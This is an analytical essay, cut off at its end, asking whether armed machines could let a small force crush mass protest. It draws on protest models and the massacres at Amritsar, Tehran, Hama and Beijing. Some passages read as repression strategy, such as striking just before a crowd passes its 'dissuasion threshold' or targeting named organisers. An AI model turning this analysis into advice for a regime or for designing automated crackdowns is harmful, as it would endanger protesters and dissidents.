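# Whether a small automated force could break mass protest by selective killing

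## Crowd size, force size and willingness to kill

Governments facing mass protest or revolt have sometimes ended it by killing people openly and in large numbers. The usual examples are Beijing in 1989, Hama in Syria in 1982 and Andijan in Uzbekistan in 2005. The enforcers in such cases (the soldiers, police and militia members who carry out a government's orders against its own population) look few beside the people they face. Observers often conclude that a ruler needs willing killers more than large numbers of them. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) quotes the sociologist Alejandro Portes making this point about Russia's failed revolution of 1905: "so long as tsarist troops were willing to fire ..."

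Armed machines would fit that conclusion uncomfortably well, since nobody has to talk a machine into shooting. If willingness is what counts, then an automated force, meaning armed machines that need few or no people to decide on and carry out each use of force, might do in small numbers what once took an army. The argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Willingness to kill is enough. If enforcers will shoot, the protest fails.
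- A small force is enough. It can be far smaller than the crowd or movement it faces, counting reserves and support as well as those who shoot.
- Machines could be that force.

Willingness to kill might be enough only when tens of thousands of other troops support the shooters by closing roads and making arrests. A small force might be enough only if it consists of people, because much of its work is knowing whom to look for. Machines might replace enforcers one for one without reducing the number a ruler needs. So a massacre that ended a protest is some evidence for the willingness claim, but it supports the small-force claim only after somebody has counted the supporting troops as well as the shooters. The usual measure is the force ratio, the number of enforcers deployed divided by the number of people protesting. Two hundred soldiers firing on 20,000 people give a ratio of 1 to 100, but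 including another 10,000 who were sealing off the city raises it to about 1 to 2.

The ruler must be willing to order the killing, and the enforcers must be willing to obey. Slantchev and Matush argue that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their leaders chose not to order a crackdown, noting that security forces in the region did disperse demonstrators when told to. Obeying an order to break up a demonstration is weak evidence that the same men would have obeyed an order to massacre the demonstrators. But if Slantchev and Matush are right, machines would have supplied obedience that those governments already had.

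### How protest threatens a ruler

Protest crowds seldom remove a government directly. One indirect way they do it is disruption, when people stop working, buying, paying and obeying. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a profile of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than massive demonstrations do. Strikers can also stay at home, which leaves a regime that rules by shooting with no crowd to fire on.

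Protest can also split the people around the ruler, because ministers, generals, judges and business owners who see a crisis growing may decide that the ruler is the problem. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily put down a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, still lost office because his Politburo colleagues pushed him out. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, count this among the cases where soldiers obeyed the government.

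The third route is defection, in which enforcers refuse orders, desert or change sides. Defection can be quiet, as when the South Korean army stayed in its barracks in 1960. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers climbed out of their armoured vehicles and took pictures with the demonstrators. Croissant and colleagues use the word only for decisions by the military as an institution, such as declining to use large-scale force or overthrowing the ruler in a coup, and not for desertions by individuals. The difference matters in practice. In Syria in 2011, elite units obeyed orders to act against protesters, and although many soldiers deserted later, the government still had units that would attack.

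The best-known numbers on defection come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, those in which security forces defected were more than four times as likely to succeed. But Stephan and Chenoweth counted any large-scale defection up to the end of a campaign, and soldiers may well change sides because they can see who is winning. The data also omit movements that a government crushed in their first days, as Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge.

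The evidence is weaker for their more famous finding, that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time against 26 percent for violent ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reran the analysis and found no clear basis in the cross-national data for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. Since 2010, governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy, according to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*. Rulers still have reason to fear defection, but twentieth-century success rates are a poor guide to a movement's odds now.

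Because machines cannot desert, an automated force can close one of the three routes, but it closes that route completely only if the people who command, supply and repair the machines also stay loyal. The other two routes, strikes and palace intrigue, remain open.

### Safety in numbers

Every one of these routes needs people to turn out (or to stop work) in large numbers, and each of them has to weigh the danger. The simplest way to express it is

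risk per person = people killed / people present.

Suppose a force can kill 50 people before a crowd scatters. Each person's risk of being killed is 1 in 10 in a crowd of 500, but 1 in 1,000 in a crowd of 50,000. A larger crowd therefore lowers the risk to each person even if the force is just as willing to kill.

Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, model this dilution mathematically. People decide one after another whether to join a movement. The ruler can punish only once, and can punish at most *B* members, picked at random. In a movement of *n* people, each member's chance of punishment is *B/n*, or 1 if *n* is smaller than *B*. If the model is simplified to a single decision, a person joins when the benefit *v* of joining exceeds the expected punishment, *C* × *B/n*, where *C* is how bad the punishment is. This is the same as *n* > *BC/v*. Jehiel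 and Leduc call the size at which people stop fearing punishment the dissuasion threshold. In the invented example, somebody who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 joins once the crowd passes 50,000.

In the model, a small force can still deter mass protest. A ruler who can strike only once prefers to wait, but knows that a strike will deter nobody once the movement has grown past a certain size, the dissuasion threshold. The threat to strike just before that point is therefore credible, and people who foresee the strike stop joining before the movement gets that large. If a protest is worth joining only above the threshold, nobody joins. Speed therefore matters as much as size, since a slow government with large resources can fail where a faster one with fewer would have deterred everyone. The outcome depends on how many people are in the street when the government acts, and hardly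 at all on the size of the population.

The formula's weak point is that it holds *B* fixed. Gunfire into a packed square can kill more people when the crowd is larger, and each person's risk then falls more slowly than the formula implies, or does not fall at all. *How social networks affect the repression-dissent puzzle* plots casualties for 6,649 protests between 1991 and 2012, and above 1,000 participants the death rate per person is close to zero. But that average includes many protests at which nobody fired, so it does not show the risk on a day when a government has decided to kill.

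### One hundred people in a square

People also differ in how many others they must see taking part before they join in. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold and built a model on it that most later work on protest still uses in some form. At the threshold, the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, first outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's running example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and much else.

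He imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will act alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else will join a single rioter. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

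If *F(x)* is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r(t)* is the share taking part at step *t*, then *r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]*. Participation stops growing where *F(r) = r*. Small changes in the distribution of thresholds can move that point a long way. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25 and gradually increased its standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2.

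A ruler cannot count on stopping a movement by removing one link or frightening one person. In Granovetter's basic model, everyone follows their threshold exactly and nobody who has joined ever leaves. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people drop out and gave each person a small chance of acting out of character, so someone with a threshold of 2 would occasionally join after seeing only one other person. With this small amount of randomness, the extreme sensitivity to a single missing threshold largely disappeared, and the effects of chance behaviour were stronger in larger groups. Both papers report theory and simulation, not evidence from real uprisings. Still, if a crowd of 100 can get past a gap by chance, a movement of a million should do so more easily.

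Thresholds can also change, and a killing can raise or lower them. It can raise them by making it riskier to join. But Granovetter noted that the arrival of a large police contingent may give people of a certain outlook more reason to take part. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, if police shot a passer-by, one of the two people with threshold 2 might become angry enough to act beside a single companion. If everybody else's threshold stayed the same, all 100 would then join. If the shooting instead frightened the others into needing ten more companions each, the gap between the lone rioter and the next-lowest threshold would widen. We can't tell from the arithmetic which would happen, because that depends on who is frightened by the shooting and who is enraged.

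Researchers say repression backfires when it causes more protest, more defection or more outside pressure. Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo argue that expectations and emotions together should produce an *n*-shaped curve, in which the next day's protest first grows and then shrinks as repression becomes harsher. The turning point is the violence threshold, and whether real governments face one is an empirical question.

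The ruler also cannot see anyone's threshold. Kuran (1989) explains in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a regime can seem unshakeable when a slight shock would bring it down. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, although the demonstrations that led to the revolution had already begun.

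### Selective and indiscriminate violence

The risk formula gives an average, which is misleading when someone chooses the victims. Selective violence targets people for what they individually did or are believed to have done, while indiscriminate violence hits people because of where they are or which group they belong to. Johnston's *State Violence and Oppositional Protest in High-Capacity Authoritarian Regimes* gives examples of both from Russia. The bombing of Grozny in the Chechen wars was indiscriminate because it hit whoever lived there. The attack on the newspaper editor Mikhail Beketov was selective. He had just called for the local leadership to resign, and men waited outside his home and beat him so badly that he lost a leg and most of his speech.

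In the earlier example of 50,000 protesters and 50 dead, each protester's risk is 1 in 1,000 if enforcers fire at random into the crowd. If all 50 dead come from a group of 200 organisers whom the government knows by name, an organiser's risk is 1 in 4 and everyone else's is zero. A larger crowd does not reduce the organisers' risk. In an extension of their model, Jehiel and Leduc similarly find that a ruler who can commit to punishing particular individuals can react much more slowly and still deter people from joining. They suggest social media activism as a natural case because posts carry a time stamp.

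The best theoretical argument for the small-force claim depends on the government knowing who did what. Slantchev and Matush argue that rulers who do not know who opposes them have to fall back on repression that makes any political action risky. This makes their own supporters more likely to stay at home and, under some conditions, makes opponents bolder. Bad information also undermines selective violence. If informers lie, the government kills the wrong people, and the killing looks random to the neighbours even though the victims were chosen from a list.

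Shooting into a demonstration falls between selective and indiscriminate violence. It meets the definition of indiscriminate violence because it hits people for being in a certain street, but people can still stay safe by staying at home. Shelling a whole district removes that safety, and much of the reason to stay out of the fight.

### Three kinds of success

A massacre of protesters can succeed in several senses. It can clear a place, which takes hours. It can end a movement, so that people stop organising and do not come back the following week or spring. It can also keep a ruler in power for years. In May 1992 Thailand's army killed dozens of demonstrators and detained thousands, but General Suchinda Kraprayoon still had to step down after the king intervened. By contrast, after troops killed hundreds in Kwangju in 1980, the revolt there failed and South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan kept power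 until 1987, when a much broader movement rose and the army would not put it down.

Croissant and colleagues found that the results varied across 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which mostly peaceful protesters demanded a ruler's removal and the police failed to contain them.

| What the military did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence for the ruler | 19 | 12 |
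| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

Rulers whose soldiers were willing to kill had a better chance of staying in power, but most of them were still out within a year. This is strong evidence against the willingness claim if success means keeping the ruler. It is weaker evidence if the aim is to preserve the regime, since in seven of those twelve cases no transition to democracy followed within three years. One year is also a short test. Bashar al-Assad is counted among the survivors of 2011, and he stayed in power until December 2024, though this involved a civil war.

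The sample is biased in the other direction, because Croissant and colleagues included only crises that the police could no longer contain. A government that shot early and faced no further trouble would not appear among the 40. The figure of twelve out of nineteen therefore covers only rulers who called in the army late, against movements that were already large.

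## Small forces and large massacres, 1919 to 1982

On 13 April 1919, fifty riflemen of the British Indian Army opened fire on a crowd of between 10,000 and 20,000 people in Amritsar, a city in the Punjab, and dispersed it in about ten minutes. No well-known case comes closer to showing that a small force is enough to break a mass protest. This section compares it with two later massacres, in Tehran in 1978 and in the Syrian city of Hama in 1982. In all three, the soldiers obeyed orders and killed openly. But the forces ranged from fifty men to perhaps 20,000, and the killings had very different results for the governments.

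### Amritsar, 1919

The unrest began over the Rowlatt Acts, which made permanent the wartime powers that let the government of British India suspend ordinary trials and restrict the press and public meetings. Mohandas Gandhi called for civil disobedience, and Amritsar held two peaceful general strikes. After the second, the district's chief official, Miles Irving, asked for more soldiers. He had fewer than 200 infantry and a few dozen mounted men for a city of 160,000, and he warned that in a riot these troops would have to abandon nine-tenths of the city.

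He was right. On 10 April the government deported two local leaders, Saifuddin Kitchlew and Satyapal, and an angry crowd set off to confront Irving. Soldiers guarding the railway crossings fired on it twice, and about ten people died that day. Inside the city, mobs killed five Europeans, burned the town hall and looted a bank's warehouses into the evening. Seventy-five armed policemen stationed across the road from the town hall did almost nothing. So three days before the massacre, a small force had fired on a crowd in the same city, and the government had lost control there. The official inquiry later split over whether the firing had caused the violence. Its British majority held that the firing was in no way the cause of the murders, while its Indian members thought it had made the crowd lose its self-control.

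About 860 reinforcements arrived within a day, bringing the total to roughly a thousand. The civil authorities handed the city over to the army, and Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer took command on the evening of the 11th. On the morning of the 13th he marched through the streets while an official stopped at 19 places to read out a ban on gatherings, but large parts of the city were not warned. Many who went to the Jallianwala Bagh that afternoon had come from villages for a festival.

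The Bagh was waste ground with buildings on almost every side and only a few narrow exits. Dyer brought 50 men with rifles, 40 Gurkhas who carried only knives, and two armoured cars, which stayed in the street because the lane was too narrow for them. He gave no warning. His men fired 1,650 rounds, went on firing as people ran for the exits, and stopped when their ammunition was nearly gone. Then they marched back to camp and left the wounded where they lay.

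The official inquiry put the dead at 379, but the Indian National Congress's own investigation put them closer to 1,500, according to historian Gajendra Singh's *Understanding the Amritsar Massacre* (1914-1918-online). Even on the official figure, between 1 in 26 and 1 in 53 of the people present died. That is a very high rate for a large crowd, and much of it was due to the walls. The crowd began to break up with the first shots, so Dyer did not need ten minutes of firing to clear the ground and had another purpose in continuing.

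Dyer wrote that he wanted "a sufficient moral effect" on the whole of the Punjab, and that dispersing the crowd was no longer the point. In testimony reprinted in Manchester Metropolitan University's *Workshop 2 India Sources Handout Massacre*, he agreed that he meant to strike terror throughout the province, and added, "I was going to punish them." He was using fifty riflemen to try to change the minds of some 20 million people, nearly all of whom were not there.

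It is harder to say whether they did than either side claimed at the time. Amritsar had no serious outbreak after the shooting, but the next day a crowd in Gujranwala, a town of 30,000, burned the post office, court, church and railway station. Attacks on telegraph lines and railways went on until about the end of April, and riots broke out in Gujrat, which had been fairly quiet. Sir Michael O'Dwyer, who governed the Punjab, called the shooting the decisive factor in crushing a rebellion. Muhammad Shafi, an Indian member of the Viceroy's council, believed it had set off the later riots.

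Neither man could separate the effect of the massacre from that of martial law. The Punjab government had asked for martial law on the afternoon of the 13th, before it knew about the shooting, and eventually applied it to five districts. Martial law brought summary courts, public floggings and, in Amritsar, an order that Indians crawl along the street where a mob had beaten a woman missionary. In May the officer commanding in Lahore said he could keep order better with 500 troops and martial law than with 2,000 troops without it. That is one soldier's judgement, but it suggests that the courts, curfews and arrests contributed substantially to keeping order.

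Gujranwala is an early case of machines used against a crowd. Rioters had cut the railway, so troops could not get there quickly, and the government sent three aeroplanes from Lahore. By the time they arrived, at about three in the afternoon, the crowd had already burned much of the town's public property. The aircraft attacked crowds with bombs and machine-gun fire. The riot was over when the first soldiers reached the town at nine that night, and the inquiry gave the aircraft much of the credit for ending it. It also found the bombing of a school and two outlying villages indefensible.

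Ahmedabad, in western India, came back under control the same week with far fewer deaths than Amritsar. Rumours that the government had arrested Gandhi had started the riots there. Troops and police killed at least 28 people, and the army announced that it would fire on any group of more than ten. Gandhi arrived on the 13th, and the next day he told a huge meeting to go back to work. The riots stopped, and the inquiry thought the main reason was probably that people had seen Gandhi free. This suggests that Dyer's methods were not the only ones available in April 1919, though the comparison is limited because Ahmedabad's rioters wanted something the government could easily give them.

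The army told Dyer to resign his command. Churchill defended that decision in a parliamentary debate in July 1920, extracted in *Churchill on Jallianwala Bagh Massacre 1919*, and called the firing "a monstrous event." But nobody prosecuted Dyer, and British newspapers raised a fund in his honour. According to 1914-1918-online, Congress's term "Punjab Wrong" covered both the massacre and this failure to punish him. Gandhi went on to lead the Non-Cooperation movement, the first campaign for independence to cover all of India. Britain still ruled India for 28 years after the massacre, but the movement that Dyer had set out to frighten came back much larger.

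### Tehran, 1978

Iran's revolution had been building for eight months before its best-known massacre. In January 1978 security forces in the city of Qom fired on seminary students and others protesting a newspaper article that insulted the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini. Estimates of the death toll range from 5 to 300. Iranian Shia mourn the dead again on the fortieth day, so each killing in effect set a date for the next protest. Forty days after the Qom shootings, police in Tabriz closed a mosque to stop the commemoration, and the clashes that followed killed at least 14 more people. Between March and May the unrest reached more than three dozen cities, according to *Protests in Iran 1979-2023*, a fact sheet from the United States Institute of Peace.

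On 7 September a huge demonstration against the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, filled the streets of Tehran. The government declared martial law, and on 8 September, which Iranians call Black Friday, soldiers opened fire on a crowd of thousands in Jaleh Square.

The most specific later count is 88 dead, with 64 protesters killed in the square and 24 elsewhere in the city. USIP gives more than 100. Another total, 118, includes 30 members of the security forces. Far higher numbers circulated at the time, including a rumour, which people traced to a gravedigger, that 50,000 had died and a bulldozer was digging the graves. Exaggerated figures persisted after the revolution. The Islamic Republic puts the death toll for the whole revolution at 60,000, while historians' estimates mostly fall between about 500 and 2,800.

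These rumours make Black Friday a stronger test of whether terror deters protest than the real toll would suggest. If fear alone decided who turned out, people who believed the army had just killed tens of thousands should have been even more likely to stay at home than people who believed it had killed 88. Nobody measured how many Iranians believed the rumours, so this inference is tentative. But protest certainly grew, and by December it had spread to nearly all the major cities and dozens of smaller towns.

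Part of the explanation is that the opposition drew in millions of people from every class, including leftists who wanted more democracy and conservatives who disliked the monarchy's westernising, at a time of high unemployment and rising prices. It would have continued even if one group's leaders had called it off or its members had become too afraid to take part.

Strikes probably did more damage than marches. Merchants had been closing the bazaars since January. In the autumn, oil workers walked out, along with many civil servants and bank staff. Oil exports, which funded the state, collapsed. Soldiers could not run the oil industry in the strikers' place, though they could guard a refinery.

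The Shah also wavered. In August he had appointed a prime minister who offered concessions. In November he installed a military government under General Gholam-Reza Azhari, but told the country on television that he had heard the message of its revolution. He left Iran on 16 January 1979, a little over four months after Black Friday. The armed forces declared themselves neutral on 11 February.

That sequence helps in judging what obedient machines could have done for the Shah. Machines would not have deserted, as growing numbers of soldiers did towards the end. But strikes and protest had already made the country ungovernable when the Shah left Iran, even though the army as an institution still supported the government and most of the troops were still under orders.

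The Shah kept switching between force and concessions, and even the higher historical estimates imply fewer than 3,000 deaths in more than a year, so one can argue that he never really tested whether willingness to kill is enough. A more ruthless ruler might well have lasted longer, and the Islamic Republic's killings in January 2026 are a later test of that idea. But this argument doesn't explain how more shooting would have got the oil flowing again. Threats can drive some strikers back to work, but someone has to identify the strikers, find them and stand over them, which takes people.

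### Hama, 1982

By 1982 the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, had been fighting Islamist rebels for more than five years and had tried hard to crush them. In June 1980, a day after an attempt on his life, soldiers flew by helicopter to Tadmor prison and killed between 500 and 1,100 prisoners. The following month the government made it a capital offence to belong to the Muslim Brotherhood, the main Islamist opposition. In April 1981 troops killed between 350 and 400 people in Hama, roughly the official toll at Amritsar. The revolt continued, and Hama rose up ten months later.

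A battle for the city followed. Michael Omer-Man, writing in the Jerusalem Post, reports that Sunni rebels were called to rise up in the early hours of 3 February, as thousands of troops closed in, and that rebels then stepped up their hit-and-run attacks. Amnesty International (2012) traces the assault to an ambush of soldiers and to attacks on officials and alleged collaborators, and Al Arabiya's *Syria’s Hama* (2012) calls the events an armed uprising. The army was retaking streets from people who shot back, not dispersing a demonstration, and it killed many residents in the process. The New Arab's *Syrians remember horrors of 1982 Hama massacre 40 years on* (2022) reports mass executions of men, women and children on the pretext that militants were in the city.

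The force that attacked Hama was large. Amnesty International puts it at 6,000 to 8,000 soldiers. New Lines Magazine reports an estimate by residents and eyewitnesses of 20,000 soldiers from the Defence Companies, a paramilitary force under the president's brother Rifaat, and from several divisions and brigades of the regular army. Hama had roughly 200,000 inhabitants, so there was one soldier for every 25 to 33 residents by the lower estimate and one for every ten by the higher. Aircraft and artillery bombarded the old quarters so that tanks and infantry could get into the narrow streets, but the operation still took 27 days.

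The estimates of the dead are all over the place:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | up to 25,000 | both sides |
| Al Arabiya | 10,000–40,000 | rebellion and crackdown |
| The New Arab | 5,000–40,000 | civilians |
| Syrian Network for Human Rights | about 40,000, plus 17,000 missing | civilians |
| PRIO Battle Deaths Dataset | 2,075–27,997 | battle deaths in the conflict |

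The last row comes from the Polynational War Memorial, an online database of wars, which also repeats a report that Rifaat al-Assad later boasted of killing 38,000. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A dataset of battle deaths, for example, is not designed to include prisoners whom soldiers shot after the fighting. But even the New Arab's lowest figure is about thirteen times the official toll at Amritsar.

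The Hama massacre ended the armed revolt by the end of February, and the Assad family faced nothing on the same scale for 29 years. Hafez died in office in 2000 and his son Bashar took over. But the massacre alone did not keep the city under control. Afterwards, New Lines Magazine reports, there were further arrests, oppressive security measures, and the systematic exclusion of people from Hama from leadership positions. Keeping this up for years takes informers, policemen and clerks as well as soldiers.

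The government could also concentrate its forces in one place. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* notes that the fighting in 1982 never grew into a full civil war. If Aleppo, Homs and Damascus had risen in the same week, the army could not have put 6,000 men into each as easily, let alone 20,000.

Something close to that happened in 2011. Protests began in Hama in March, and on 1 July, by one count, more than 400,000 people, about twice the city's population at the time of the massacre, joined the largest demonstration yet against Bashar al-Assad. The army besieged Hama for a month, killed at least 216 people and suppressed the protests there. But this time much of the country was protesting too, and Foreign Exchanges calls the siege the first battle of the civil war. By the following February, according to Al Arabiya, human rights groups had counted more than 6,000 dead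 across Syria, and the revolt was continuing.

Fear of the Assads may have faded within a generation, since many of the marchers in 2011 were too young to remember 1982. But they had also just watched crowds bring down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, which could have made them bolder even if that fear was as strong as ever. One city's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Bashar al-Assad used far more violence than his father had, and for much longer, but still lost control of much of the country. He held the rest with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force. When rebels attacked from the north-west at the end of November 2024, his army mostly fell back or went home. The rebels took Hama on 5 December, and Assad fled Damascus three days later. The regime had lasted almost 43 years after the massacre, but it spent the last 13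 in a war it could not have survived on its own.

### Which of the three supports a small force

| | Amritsar 1919 | Tehran 1978 | Hama 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 10,000–20,000 unarmed people | a crowd of thousands | armed rebels in a city of about 200,000 |
| Force | 50 riflemen, with roughly 1,000 troops in the city | soldiers under martial law, number uncertain | 6,000–20,000 troops with tanks, artillery and aircraft |
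| Deaths | 379 (official) to about 1,500 | about 90 to 120 | most estimates between 5,000 and 40,000 |
| Time taken | ten minutes | one day | 27 days |
| Later result | city quiet, national movement grew | Shah gone in four months | revolt over, no comparable rising until 2011 |

Only Amritsar supports the claim, and only if success means clearing a place. The ratio of riflemen to crowd was between 1 to 200 and 1 to 400, or between 1 to 10 and 1 to 20 counting all of the thousand or so troops in the city. A defender of the small-force claim could fairly object that those troops were holding down all of Amritsar, not only the people in the Bagh. Measured against the city's 160,000 inhabitants, they come to about 1 to 160, which is still a small force and the best figure for the claim from any of these cases.

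Several facts complicate this case. The crowd was unarmed, hemmed in by walls and mostly not expecting soldiers to fire. The rest of the British Indian Army backed the thousand soldiers and had sent 600 men from Lahore and Jullundur in less than a day. The failure of 10 April also needs explaining. Between the 10th and the 13th the army became far more ruthless, but it also had several times as many soldiers in the city. Dyer's admirers credited the ruthlessness, but the order of events is just as consistent with the extra soldiers being the main cause of the change in outcome.

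Hama is good evidence for the willingness claim, at least for a generation, but bad evidence for the small-force claim. Assad's was the only one of the three governments to end the movement it was fighting, and it needed by far the most soldiers per inhabitant. The comparison is a little unfair, because protesters do not have to be fought house to house, and clearing an unarmed Hama would have taken fewer men and no artillery. In Tehran, the soldiers obeyed orders to fire, but the government still fell.

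None of these three cases is a clean test, because Dyer's superiors disowned him, the Shah lost his nerve, and Assad was fighting a guerrilla war. A better test would be a large unarmed movement against a government that was willing to kill and stayed willing. China in 1989 comes closer to that.

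## Beijing, Leipzig and Timișoara in 1989

In April 1989 students gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformist official whom Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had dismissed. The mourning grew into a protest against corruption, inequality and inflation. According to The National Interest's *Tiananmen*, more than a million people filled the centre of the capital, and the movement reached 370 other cities. The protesters were unarmed, and Deng did not change his mind after deciding in mid-May to use force. Beijing therefore tests the willingness claim better than Amritsar, Tehran or Hama. It also allows a comparison, because the army first tried to enter the city without permission to shoot, then tried again two weeks later with permission.

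Two other communist governments faced large crowds later that year. East Germany had armed men ready in Leipzig but did not use them against the crowd. Romania's forces opened fire in Timișoara, and a firing squad executed the country's ruler eight days later.

### May: rifles, but no permission to use them

The first force sent into Beijing had plenty of weapons. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a transcript of the court-martial of Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army. On 18 May, Xu's superiors told him the 38th was to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by the 20th, with ammunition. When he asked what the order meant by "other weapons", they said heavy machine guns. But the army's instructions of 20 May forbade troops to use lethal force even if protesters threatened their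 lives.

When word of martial law leaked out on 19 May, tens of thousands of Beijing residents blocked the main junctions and stopped units from about ten armies on their way into the city. Robin Munro, a Human Rights Watch researcher who saw it, told PBS that housewives and retired workers climbed onto the troop trucks and told the soldiers to go home. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, was in a convoy of 10,000 men that was stranded for three days on Chang'an Avenue, the main road to Tiananmen Square. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes how students and residents brought these soldiers food and took them to toilets while arguing with them. The commanders grew worried about their men's loyalty and ordered them to withdraw.

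Soldiers who can neither shoot nor move have to listen to the crowd around them. An automated force would have had a real advantage in May 1989 because protesters could not have appealed to it. But a thousand people standing in front of a machine would still have blocked it, as they would a lorry, unless it had permission to hurt people.

The army failed again on the night of 2 June, when it tried to slip soldiers, many of them unarmed, into the city. By dawn the leading soldiers in one large group had retreated nearly four miles from downtown, and others had fallen asleep near a subway station. The Los Angeles Times (1989) suggested that the authorities had misjudged public resistance, as they apparently had in May.

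### June: "at any cost"

Between the two attempts, the army indoctrinated its soldiers. A witness interviewed by PBS recalled that the government kept the troops apart from residents until it ordered them in. The men studied Deng's speeches, and their officers told them that a subversive minority was trying to overthrow the Communist Party. Former soldiers told Jacobs and Buckley that the instructions changed on 3 June, when the army was told to retake the square by the following morning "at any cost".

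The leadership approved live fire at about half past nine or ten that night. It passed the decision down by word of mouth, without saying when to shoot or whether to aim at people, and the message probably did not reach every unit.

The worst killing was on the western approach, where the 38th Army was advancing under a new commander. Its men first tried tear gas, rubber bullets and shots in the air, but the crowd threw rocks and held its ground. At about half past ten, some ten kilometres from the square, soldiers fired into the crowd, which fell back in shock. At Muxidi, a bridge about halfway to the square, protesters had parked buses across the road and set them on fire. A riot squad charged and retreated under a hail of bricks. Then regular troops came forward shooting, and some of them sprayed the apartment blocks along the avenue with gunfire, killing people in their homes.

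Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th, remembered no order to aim at people. He described soldiers shaking with fear and rage after the crowd attacked their vehicles with iron bars. So some of the willingness to kill that night arose from the fighting, and a government could not have counted on it in advance.

The army reached the square between midnight and two in the morning. Several thousand students were still there, and most of them left before dawn after negotiating safe passage with an officer. Most of the killing therefore happened on the roads, where the army killed people to get through to the square. But the killing continued after the students left, when tanks drove into a column of them returning to their colleges and killed 11 at the Liubukou junction.

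The comparison between May and June supports the willingness claim, but other things had changed besides permission to kill. The soldiers had spent two weeks in isolation, the force had grown, and residents who had turned the army back before did not expect it to shoot. The best evidence that permission mattered most comes from 3 June alone, when tear gas and warning shots failed but live fire by the same troops on the same road worked within the hour.

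That still does not prove that only killing would have worked. In an assessment, the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, complained that the troops lacked shields, helmets and tear gas. A well-equipped riot force might have cleared the square with far fewer deaths, though it would have had great difficulty with the crowds at Muxidi.

### Two hundred thousand soldiers

The most careful count of the troops comes from Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests. His *Foreword to ‘The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth’* (2017) lists the units and puts the total at over 200,000. The troops came from 14 of the army's 24 group armies, along with an airborne corps, the Beijing garrison, separate tank and artillery divisions, and the city's armed police. Jacobs and Buckley give a range of 180,000 to 250,000.

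Wu reached his figure without secret archives. After the crackdown, the government publicly decorated hundreds of soldiers but hid their units behind five-digit codes. Wu told Cao (2016), in *The Historian of the Tiananmen Movement and the June Fourth Massacre*, that he matched the codes to real units by reading veterans' websites, where former soldiers looking for comrades mentioned both. He then added up the sizes of the units that had entered the city. Armies sent only some of their men, including the 38th, which had about 70,000. The list of units is therefore more certain than the total, which depends on how close each unit was to full strength.

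The number of soldiers who led the advance is much less certain. According to the New Statesman, detachments from at least 11 armies forced their way in on the night of 3 June. It also estimates that perhaps 100,000 protesters were packed into the square. The best guide to the size of the 38th Army's column is the army's orders for May, which gave a figure of 15,000 men. If it sent about as many in June, the column responsible for the worst of the killing was less than a tenth of the whole force.

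| Soldiers counted | People counted | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (38th Army, May order) | 100,000 in the square | 1 to 7 |
| 200,000 (all troops) | 100,000 in the square | 2 to 1 |
| 200,000 | 1 million at the movement's height | 1 to 5 |
| 200,000 | about 10 million residents | 1 to 50 |

Even the force in the first row, which leaves out all other units, was larger relative to the crowd than Dyer's garrison was to the crowd in the Jallianwala Bagh. Beijing had about three times as many soldiers per resident as Amritsar, but fewer than Hama.

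Estimates of the dead vary even more than estimates of the troops. Human Rights in China has published a list of 155 named victims, which is a documented minimum. The government's figure was about 300, including many soldiers. Jacobs and Buckley report estimates of civilian deaths from the hundreds to more than 1,000, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* (1989) gives 3,000. The highest common figure, 10,000, goes back to a cable from the British ambassador, who had it second-hand, and it deserves little weight. The news article *Tiananmen Square massacre* gives 10,000 below the headline but says in its text that hundreds died. Wu, who has spent decades on the subject, told Cao that he could not give a number.

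The killing in Beijing worked for China's rulers. It cleared the square, and the Communist Party still governs China. The United States and European countries cut off military technology and the World Bank suspended $780 million in loans, but the protest movement did not return. Other governments have noticed, and Iranian planners reportedly took Beijing as a model.

### The general who said no, and the army that went without him

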